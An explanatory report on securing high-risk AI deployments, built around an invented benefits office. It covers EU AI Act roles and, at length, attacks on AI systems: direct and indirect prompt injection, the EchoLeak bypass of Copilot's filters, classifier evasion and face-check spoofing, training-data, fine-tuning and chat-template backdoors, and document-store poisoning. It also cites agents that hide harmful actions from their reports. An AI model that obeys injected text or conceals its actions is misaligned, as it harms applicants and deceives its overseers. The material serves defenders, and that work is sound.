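# Penetration testing, monitoring and security skills for organisations that deploy high-risk AI

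## Who deploys high-risk AI, and who else it affects

Public offices, banks, employers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or treatment. These systems are software running on networks, so criminals can attack them like any other software. They also have weaknesses of their own, because a trained model's behaviour depends on data and text that outsiders can sometimes influence. Organisations look for these weaknesses through penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to show what harm a real attacker could do. Organisations also monitor the system once it is in use, since no test covers everything that people will later feed into it. Both activities require skills that an organisation must either have or buy.

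Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended it. For security purposes, a high-risk AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. EU law gives the label only to listed classes of system, so a system can be dangerous without being legally high-risk.

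### A benefits office and its two objectives

In an invented example, a city benefits office handles 300 applications each working day. Applicants send in documents such as payslips, a lease or a doctor's letter. An AI assistant reads them and looks up caseworkers' notes on the applicant's earlier cases. It then recommends granting the application, refusing it, or escalating it to a caseworker for a closer look, and it sends the applicant letters. The city bought the assistant from a software company, which had built it on a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text that can read and write text) bought from another firm.

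The office has set two objectives that must hold even during an attack. The review objective is that the office refuses no application without a caseworker's review. The privacy objective is that an applicant's data reaches only the applicant and the staff who handle the case. Testers can tell whether they have succeeded, because a single refusal letter with no review on record breaks the first objective, and a single letter containing somebody else's medical details breaks the second.

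The review objective is at risk mainly because the assistant can send letters. If the assistant could only recommend refusals, a fault could not lead to one unless a person acted on the recommendation. The objective also has gaps. A caseworker could meet it on paper by approving every refusal after ten seconds. It doesn't cover applications that sit in the escalation queue for months, because the office never refuses them, but the applicants have no money in the meantime.

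### Provider and deployer

The European Commission's online edition of the Act gives the legal definitions in *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The software company is therefore the provider of the assistant, and the benefits office is its deployer. The firm that developed the language model is also a provider, but of the model rather than the assistant.

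*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a scholarly mapping of the law, distinguishes six kinds of operator and describes how one can turn into another, so that accountability follows control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out three ways in which a deployer may take on a provider's obligations: putting its own name on a high-risk system already in service, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

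An office could change an AI system's purpose without much thought. For example, a manager might take the general writing assistant that staff use to draft letters and set it up to judge whether applicants qualify. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the office, as the new provider, documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the office could have a provider's obligations while knowing very little about how the system fails.

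It can also be unclear who the deployer is. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* describes a July 2026 letter in which sixteen arbitral institutions warned the Commission that its draft might place obligations on the wrong actors. If a tribunal uses AI in a case that an institution administers, either the tribunal or the institution might be the regulated party. A city that runs its benefits service jointly with its neighbours faces much the same problem, and should agree with them in writing who is responsible for the system before an attack happens.

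### Third parties

A third party, or "affected person" in the Act's terms, is anyone the system affects who is outside the deployer and the provider. Applicants are the obvious example, but an application also contains data about people who did not apply, such as the applicant's children, a former partner, or the doctor who signed a letter.

Applicants are in a different position from the office in ways that matter for security. They bear the loss if the assistant wrongly recommends refusal and a tired caseworker agrees. An applicant may then miss the rent, while the office may not notice any loss. Applicants also did not choose the system and usually cannot go elsewhere, because there is no competing benefits office. The European Commission observes in its draft guidelines that people who apply for essential benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to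 the authority.

Third parties cannot inspect the system either. An applicant sees a letter, and has no access to the model, its instructions or the records of what it did. Even people with access may struggle. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result, so it may be difficult to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in a public benefit application. Many third parties do not know that an AI system was involved. Article 26 of the Act, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 26* page, will oblige deployers of systems like this one to tell people that they are subject to its use. A notice on the application form may still never reach the former partner, and an applicant who reads it cannot learn from it that an attacker has tampered with the result.

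An organisation that loses money when its defences fail can use its expected losses as a rough guide to how much protection to buy. The benefits office would spend too little on that basis, because most of the loss falls on other people. Organisations also learn about attacks when victims complain. A bank customer notices a payment she did not make, but an applicant who is wrongly refused may believe the decision was correct. The office therefore has to look for such harm itself, and count harm to outsiders when it decides what to test.

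The Act uses "third party" in other senses. Article 15, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", and those third parties are attackers. In the amended Article 25, a third party is a firm that supplies a model, tool or service to the provider. From here on, this report uses "third party" only for an affected outsider, and calls the other two attackers and suppliers. One person can still be both an attacker and a third party at different times. An applicant who hides an instruction to the model in a payslip (a prompt injection) is attacking the system, but he is a third party if somebody else's attack exposes his file.

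### The parts of the system, and who controls them

The language model is only one part of what the office runs. An attacker can start from any of the parts below, and the office controls some of them much better than others.

| Part | In the benefits office | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads documents and drafts text | Its developer. The office can refuse or delay a new version only if its contract allows that |
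| Instructions | Standing text that tells the model its task and the eligibility rules | The provider writes the core and the office supplies the local rules |
| Retrieved documents | Case notes and applicants' papers | The office controls the notes and who may edit them. Applicants control what is in their own papers |
| Tools | Functions that search case notes and send letters | The provider builds them and the office decides what they may do |
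| Sensors | The office's scanner and applicants' phone cameras | The office controls only the scanner |
| Human reviewer | The caseworker | The office, through training, workload and authority |
| Ordinary servers and accounts | Staff logins, the case database, the provider's servers | The office and the provider, each for its own |

In other deployments the sensors matter far more, for instance where a system acts on what a camera or a patient monitor picks up.

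Deployers have only partial control over a high-risk AI system, and their legal duties reflect this. Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires them to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to keep the system's logs, but only to the extent that they control the data and the logs. Article 15 covers the system's design and development, which are the provider's work. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against corrupted training data and against inputs that cause a model to make a mistake.

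A deployer can still limit the harm from a model it cannot change. The benefits office cannot fix a model that mistakes a sentence in a payslip for an instruction, but it can restrict the search tool to the current applicant's file, so that a misled model has no other file to leak. It can also make the letter tool block any refusal letter that lacks a caseworker's recorded approval. Both restrictions are ordinary software that works the same way every time, and they protect the two objectives whatever the model does. They depend on secure accounts, though, because an attacker who steals a caseworker's password can record the approval himself.

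Security specialists usually sort the possible harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can access it; if it fails, a violent former partner may learn an applicant's new address from a misdirected letter. Integrity means that nobody changes data or the system's behaviour without authority; if it fails, an eligible applicant may lose her grant because of an altered case note. Availability means that the system works when people need it; if it fails for five working days and the office has no manual fallback, 1,500 applications wait and some applicants fall behind with the rent. The privacy objective covers confidentiality and the review objective covers part of integrity, but neither covers availability, so the office also needs a plan for outages.

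### What counts as high-risk, and two hard cases

An AI system can be high-risk under EU law in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires to be independently assessed before sale. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, under eight headings such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The benefits office's assistant falls under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

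Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the assistant remains high-risk even though a caseworker reviews its recommendations. The Commission's view is that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and its examples of high-risk AI include a system that recommends a grant or refusal to a case handler. There are exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but a specific recommendation on a case goes beyond preparation. Splitting the assistant into a reader, a searcher and a recommender would not exempt it either, because the Commission assesses linked components together. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but on this point they stay close to the wording of the list.

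A spam filter in a hospital is harder to classify, but it is probably not high-risk. *Risk levels*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists email spam filters among applications that pose no particular risk. The list of critical infrastructure in Annex III covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals. Even within those sectors, the European Commission's draft excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, such as a tool that detects suspicious email addresses. The European Union's 2026 amendment treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A hospital's spam filter might meet that condition, but it would also have to be part of a product that needs an independent assessment, and a hospital's mail system is very unlikely to be one.

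So the filter is almost certainly not high-risk in law, but it could still be dangerous, depending on what the hospital sends by email. If the filter quarantines an urgent blood result emailed by the laboratory and the ward doesn't see it until the next morning, the patient may be seriously harmed. If the laboratory also telephones urgent results, the same mistake does very little harm. The hospital should probably stop relying on email for urgent results, which is cheaper than testing and monitoring the filter as if it were a medical device. A hospital that cannot stop relying on email should treat the filter as high-risk, whatever its legal status.

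Whether a chatbot that gives benefits advice is high-risk depends on whom it advises and about what. The European Commission's draft gives examples of chatbots that serve case handlers. One that answers legal questions about a particular person's application is high-risk, since the answers materially influence the decision, but one that only retrieves facts, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt if the case handler reviews the information. The draft has no example of a chatbot that advises the public. The closest is a system that matches people with support services using anonymised data and pre-fills their applications. The Commission does not consider it high-risk because the system does not evaluate eligibility.

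A public chatbot that explains benefit rules in general terms resembles the customer-service chatbots that the Bundesnetzagentur considers to pose no particular risk. But if the chatbot asks for a person's income and rent and then tells her that she does not qualify, that looks very much like evaluating eligibility. A provider could reply that its product only offers information and that the office decides nothing until somebody applies. That reply is weak from the point of view of the person affected. If the answer is wrong and she believes it, she never applies, so there is no file for a caseworker to review and no refusal for her to appeal. The office could meet its review objective and she would still go without the money. A deployer should therefore treat such a chatbot as high-risk once it gives answers about a person's own circumstances, even while the legal position is unsettled.

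## Attacks through what the system reads or senses

The benefits office's assistant has to read documents that the office requests from strangers. An attacker can submit one, and the text in it can change what the assistant does. The attacker doesn't need a caseworker's password or access to the city's servers.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, explain this by separating a system's resources, such as servers, accounts and databases, from its behaviour, such as the recommendations it makes. In ordinary software, a programmer specifies the system's behaviour, so an attacker often has to take control of a resource to change it. A trained model derives its behaviour from its input, so someone who controls part of that input may change the behaviour and leave every resource intact. In their running example, an assistant sorts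 alerts for a security team. An attacker plants text in material that the assistant later looks up, the assistant downgrades a serious alert, and no analyst sees it. A later check of the logins and servers would find no sign of a break-in.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A language model receives its whole task as one run of text. In the benefits office, the software joins the provider's standing instructions, the eligibility rules, the case notes and the applicant's documents before passing them to the model. Developers train models to give the standing instructions priority, but this learned tendency can fail. Older attacks on databases also hide commands in data, and programmers can largely prevent them by checking that the input has the expected form. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that this remedy doesn't work for language models, because a letter in ordinary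 language has no fixed form to check.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. For example, a clinic's assistant might be instructed to share only the user's own records. The attacker might send it a message that looks like a new instruction from the clinic, or one that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model continues as though it had already approved the request. If the model treats the text as genuine, it does what the attacker asks.

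An indirect prompt injection reaches the model through material that somebody else asks it to process:

1. The attacker writes an instruction to the model into a document, email or web page, often where a person won't notice it.
2. The document enters the system in the normal way. In the benefits office, an applicant uploads it.
3. Somebody with no part in the attack sets the assistant to work, such as a caseworker who opens the day's applications.
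4. The software copies the document's text into the model's input, next to the real instructions.
5. The model acts on the planted instruction, for example by using one of its tools, and then reports on its task as though nothing unusual had happened.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that cause a harmful action and leave no trace of it in the assistant's final answer, which makes them hard to catch. In one simulated scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. Most assistants of this kind keep a record of their actions, but the researchers consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

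### The confused deputy

Prompt injection does the most damage when the model has powers that the attacker lacks. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into misusing it. The term comes from Norm Hardy, who described a compiler (a program that translates other programs into runnable form) with permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission gave the compiler the name of the billing file in that folder as the place to save its output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user did not need to steal the compiler's permission, because the compiler could not distinguish whose authority it was using for each request.

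A language model with tools has the same problem in a worse form, because Hardy's user could only supply a file name, whereas a document can contain any request that can be put into words. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which a participant, over several messages, led a simulated assistant to look up another patient's medical records and disclose them. The assistant was allowed to open those records, but the participant was not. No real patient was involved, but in a working clinic this would have harmed a patient who had taken no part in the conversation and would probably never have learned of it.

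### Cases outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented flaw of this kind in a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential details into its answer in a way that made the employee's software send them to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which websites the software could contact.

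The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against real victims. An employee's files also contain information about customers, job applicants and colleagues, so the flaw put them at risk as well as the employee who received the email. None of these people could have protected themselves, and the companies using Copilot could not have repaired the flaw.

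People whose documents compete with others' also have a reason to hide instructions in them. A job applicant could hide one in a CV that an employer's AI will rank, and a researcher could hide one in a paper that a reviewer will pass to an AI for an opinion. If this works, it harms the employer or journal, but it most clearly harms the candidate who doesn't get the interview or the author whose paper is turned down, neither of whom can see the competing documents. Recruitment attacks like this need little originality. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of attacks that began with harmless material, such as a job application, and then gave the attacker's commands. With only small changes of wording, these attacks worked in three scenarios and against nine models.

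### Evasion, and the deception of cameras and identity checks

Many high-risk systems contain classifiers rather than language models. A classifier returns a label or a score for each input, such as the probability that a payslip is forged or the similarity between two faces. It takes no instructions, so prompt injection does not apply, but an attacker can alter the input until the model returns a wrong result, which is called evasion.

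A simple model shows why small alterations can be enough. Suppose that a forgery detector adds up the brightness of each pixel in a scanned payslip, multiplied by a weight for that pixel, and flags the document if the total exceeds a threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can shift every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, which then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With 10,000 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 in each pixel, the score falls by 10. No single change is visible, but together they may bring the payslip's score below the threshold. Modern image classifiers are far more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly the same way. The attacker does not need to know the weights, because he can develop the alteration on a similar model and then try it on the real one, though printing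 and rescanning the page may destroy such fine changes.

Attackers can also alter the scene in front of a sensor. To pass a face check, an attacker may hold up a photograph or a screen, or wear a mask. They may also bypass the camera and feed the software a recorded or computer-generated video, which is easier when the check runs on their own phone. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe how a crafted face or other biometric sample could get an unauthorised person accepted even though the login server remained secure. They also describe an inspection system in which a manipulated image hides a critical fault. Such an attack endangers the people who later rely on the faulty part.

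If the benefits office let applicants change their bank details after a face check on their phones, an attacker who fooled the check could redirect somebody else's grant, and the victim would find out when her rent payment failed. The office could require a closer match, but that would also reject more genuine applicants. If the check turned away 2% of them and 300 used it each day, six people a day would need another way to prove who they are. Confirming any change of bank account through the contact details already on file would help more, because it does not depend on the camera.

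### Catalogues of attacks

Deployers can use several public catalogues of these techniques as checklists. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The list also covers the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires. OWASP has a separate top ten for machine learning in general. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, sets out the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. *NIST AI 100-2*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy that defines terms such as evasion and poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns or draws its answers).

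Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that the same model error may be irrelevant in one system and critical in another, so the catalogues do not show a deployer which attacks matter in its own case. The benefits office would have to check which of the listed attacks could cause a refusal without a caseworker's review or send an applicant's data to a stranger.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The 2025 competition was the largest public test up to that point of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out tasks. For a month, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these led a model to break the rules of its deployment. Every model showed every kind of harmful behaviour the organisers targeted at least once.

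Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, at 4.2% of sessions for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. About 3.4% of all 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a rate that is not directly comparable with the per-session figures.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a follow-up competition limited to indirect injection, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To count, an attack had to achieve the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the final answer. Software checked the actions, and a language model graded the answers. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tasks that relied on tools, which most resemble the benefits office's work, were the most vulnerable, with an average attack success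 rate of 4.8%. The lower figures do not prove that models had improved since 2025, because the scenarios, scoring and denominator had all changed.

Attackers in the follow-up could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that an applicant who sends a payslip lacks. However, each attack had only one turn in which to work. The researchers describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in a real deployment.

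Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which report how they tested a model. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests with 1,130 attacks from the same line of competitions, selected because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and other developers' models as they are publicly available, with whatever safeguards they include.

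OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The new model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. The attacks came from an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the model may well resist them better than it would resist an inventive person. Direct attacks succeeded far less often than indirect ones against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the usual pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on it succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

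Testing with a fixed set of attacks can also make a model look more secure than it is. Anthropic warns that a model may resist known patterns and still fall to new ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* makes the same criticism of OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5, which covered one type of connection and used attacks OpenAI already knew.

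### What repeated attempts do to the figure

Attackers can try repeatedly, so the success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test that used especially strong attacks, run by Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran the public competitions. VentureBeat reports on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. The table's results for the other models come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

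| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks from the competition | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8, attacks from the competition | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | Anthropic |
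| Claude Opus 5, attacks from the competition | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | Anthropic |

The rows come from different tests, so only the last three are comparable. The success rate after repeated attempts cannot be calculated from the first column alone. If the fifteen attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol had been independent, 3.1% would have become about 38%. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others.

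In Anthropic's tests of coding tasks, the attack success rate depended heavily on how it was measured. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, it succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). A provider quoting the first figure and a deployer quoting the second could give very different impressions of the same product.

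Attackers can practise on a different system from the one they intend to attack. In the follow-up competition, the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker could therefore spend a week testing documents on a model he can use freely and then send the benefits office a single upload, so limiting the number of uploads would do little to stop him.

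The choice of model makes a large difference. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports newer results from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models whose weights anyone can download generally did worse. A city that chose such a model to keep applicants' data on its own servers could end up with an assistant that is much easier for applicants to steer.

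The benefits office can roughly estimate how many hidden instructions would succeed each year. It handles 300 applications a day over 250 working days, or 75,000 a year. If one in 500 contained a hidden instruction, that would be 150 attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, fewer than one a year would work, and at 8.5% about thirteen would. The share of dishonest applicants is a guess, and the success rates come from attackers who knew more than an applicant does but whose attempts included many failed experiments. The estimate still shows that using a good model does not safely reduce the expected number of successful attacks to zero.

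### One applicant's upload, another applicant's case

Suppose a man applying for housing support wants to find his former partner, who has moved and also receives benefits. He uploads a lease containing a hidden instruction to look up her file and include her address in his confirmation letter. If the assistant's search tool covers every applicant and its letter tool sends whatever text the model writes, he may receive her address in the post, even though nobody at the office has done anything unusual. The assistant has acted as a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it, and the privacy objective has failed for a woman who had no part in the application.

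Limiting searches to the current applicant's file would stop this particular attack. But the two of them once shared a tenancy, so the office has filed the lease under both names. Months later, she applies for a grant. The assistant reads her file, including his lease, and a second hidden passage leads it to recommend refusal. It gives undeclared income as a plausible reason and does not mention the lease. A caseworker reads the recommendation, finds nothing odd and approves it. The review objective has been met because a person reviewed the refusal, but she has still lost money she was entitled to.

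### Defences, and what each leaves exposed

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has conceded that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. A deployer's realistic aim is to make attacks rarer and limit the harm when one succeeds.

Giving the model less authority, as the restricted search tool does, is the most dependable measure. The office could go further with a letter tool that fills in a fixed template and sends it only to the address on file, leaving no space for another person's details. An attacker can still exploit whatever authority remains. An assistant that recommends decisions, for example, can still recommend the wrong one. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were part of the agent's normal work, such as marking an email as read, so limits on unusual actions would not have stopped them.

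Separating trusted from untrusted text addresses the cause more directly. The simplest version marks outside material and tells the model never to obey anything inside the marks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft technique of this kind, called spotlighting. It helps, but the model can still obey marked text by mistake. Microsoft has also developed a stricter approach called FIDES, in which ordinary software tracks where information came from and blocks actions that untrusted material should not influence.

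The benefits office could apply the same idea by using two models. One, with no tools, would read each document and fill in a form with fields for the monthly income, the rent and the dates. The other, which has the tools, would see only the form. A field that accepts only numbers would block instructions but not false figures, so the office would still have to guard against forgery. A doctor's letter about an unusual illness would not fit into such fields, and if the form had a free-text box, an attacker could use it to pass instructions to the second model. The office also cannot fully isolate the recommendation from applicants' documents, because they are the evidence for its decision.

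Filters look for suspicious text coming into the system or suspicious actions it tries to take. Anthropic uses both kinds in some products, so an attack has to get past both. In its tests of Opus 5 in a web browser, attacks got through in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with both filters on. Its coding tests used only the filter on incoming text, which reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40. As EchoLeak showed, attackers can write text to get past a filter. Filters can also flag harmless documents, and in the benefits office a false alarm could delay someone's grant because they uploaded an oddly formatted letter. A flagged document should go to a caseworker quickly, while processing of the application continues.

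Human confirmation works best when the person can see what the system is about to do. A caseworker who reads only the assistant's summary relies on text that the attack may have influenced. Before approving a refusal, she should see the original documents, the passage that supports the recommendation, and the name of whoever supplied it. In the shared lease case, she would then notice that the evidence against the applicant came from the applicant's former partner. The original documents may contain text she can't see, so the office should also show her the text as the model received it. She needs enough time to read it and the authority to disagree with the recommendation.

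## Attacks on data, models and suppliers

A hidden instruction in a payslip usually affects one case. An attacker who wants to affect many cases can poison the text on which a developer trains the model, the finished model before the provider installs it, or the store of documents from which the assistant draws its answers. The benefits office controls the document store and can influence the choice of model, but has no say over the training text.

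### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who plants text there often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In the benefits office, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a covering letter, and the model might respond to it by recommending that the office grant the claim.

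Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

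An attacker could plausibly publish 250 documents, but the experiment doesn't show that this would be enough to corrupt a commercial assistant. Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and the behaviours they triggered as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

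Their results on fine-tuning matter more to a deployer. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of examples, which a provider might use to teach the assistant how the office decides cases. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on data that included poisoned examples, which taught the models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples.

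If the provider fine-tunes the assistant on the office's past decisions, poisoned training data can come from the office itself. A large archive would not dilute a dishonest caseworker's false entries. The office can prevent much of this by recording who wrote each example, having a second person check a sample of each author's work, and leaving out decisions that were overturned on appeal.

Poisoned text can also do harm without a trigger. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 study in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. A clinic that chose between models by those scores would not have noticed the difference.

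Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. In a clinic where harmful answers are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Checking answers is still more practical for a deployer than checking training text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, describes expert screening of the training data as impractical and prohibitively expensive.

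### Bought and downloaded models

Anyone can download an open model (one whose weights, its learned parameters, are public), alter it and publish the altered copy. The copy's files may contain malicious code that runs on the office's servers when somebody loads the model. Or the attacker may have changed the weights so that the model misjudges some applicants. A file format that cannot contain runnable code prevents the first attack but, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself. The survey found no standard way to verify a model's integrity across the sites that distribute models.

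Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the published one has a similar limit. A match shows that nobody changed the file after publication, but it cannot reveal earlier changes. New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, points this out in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance it issued jointly with agencies in other countries. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can also add a backdoor without changing a model's weights. The researchers altered only the small template that comes with a model and arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Automated scans on the largest site for open models missed these backdoors. Users often treat a high download count as a sign of safety, but it doesn't show whether someone has altered the template.

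Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the backdoor persisted after researchers fine-tuned backdoored models on clean examples of tool use and web browsing. They had poisoned a quarter or half of the original training examples, far more than most attackers could, so a weaker backdoor might have faded. Still, a provider can't assume that training a downloaded model on the office's own cases will remove a backdoor.

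Backdoor detection is unreliable. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that its developers tested on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. The scanner identified four of the five, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A city relying on it would have to reject all 22 models or risk accepting the one with an unidentified backdoor. The developers used these same models while building the scanner, so it may do worse on others.

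A deployer can end up with a tampered model by choosing an unofficial copy because it is smaller or cheaper to run. It can largely prevent this by insisting on a copy from the original developer and requiring the provider to list every component, with its version and source. The NCSC recommends such a list, known as an AI bill of materials. If a tampered model still gets through, the limits on the assistant's search and letter tools continue to apply.

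### The document store

For each application, software searches a store of eligibility rules, guidance and case notes for relevant passages and gives them to the assistant's model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add to the store can change the assistant's answers without touching the model. According to *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attacker doesn't need access to the search software's inner workings either. In the paper's example, a medical assistant answers "syphilis" after such an attack when asked which disease HIV causes.

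The attack works only if the search selects the attacker's passage and the model then bases its answer on it. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) reports that in the best-known experiment, PoisonedRAG by Zou and colleagues, five planted passages per question were enough for a success rate of 90% to 97% in a store of millions of documents. However, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a later reproduction in which success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The results may differ because of how many genuine passages also answer the chosen question. If so, a rarely used rule that appears in a single paragraph of the rulebook would be an easy target even in a very large store.

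Suppose someone with a stolen staff password adds a false rule to the assistant's rulebook, saying that self-employed applicants must provide two years of audited accounts. If one applicant in 25 is self-employed, the rule affects 12 of the office's 300 daily applications, or about 250 in a month of 21 working days. A caseworker who checks the assistant's reasoning finds the rule in the rulebook and approves the refusal. Marking outside text as untrusted would not help, because the assistant is supposed to rely on the rulebook.

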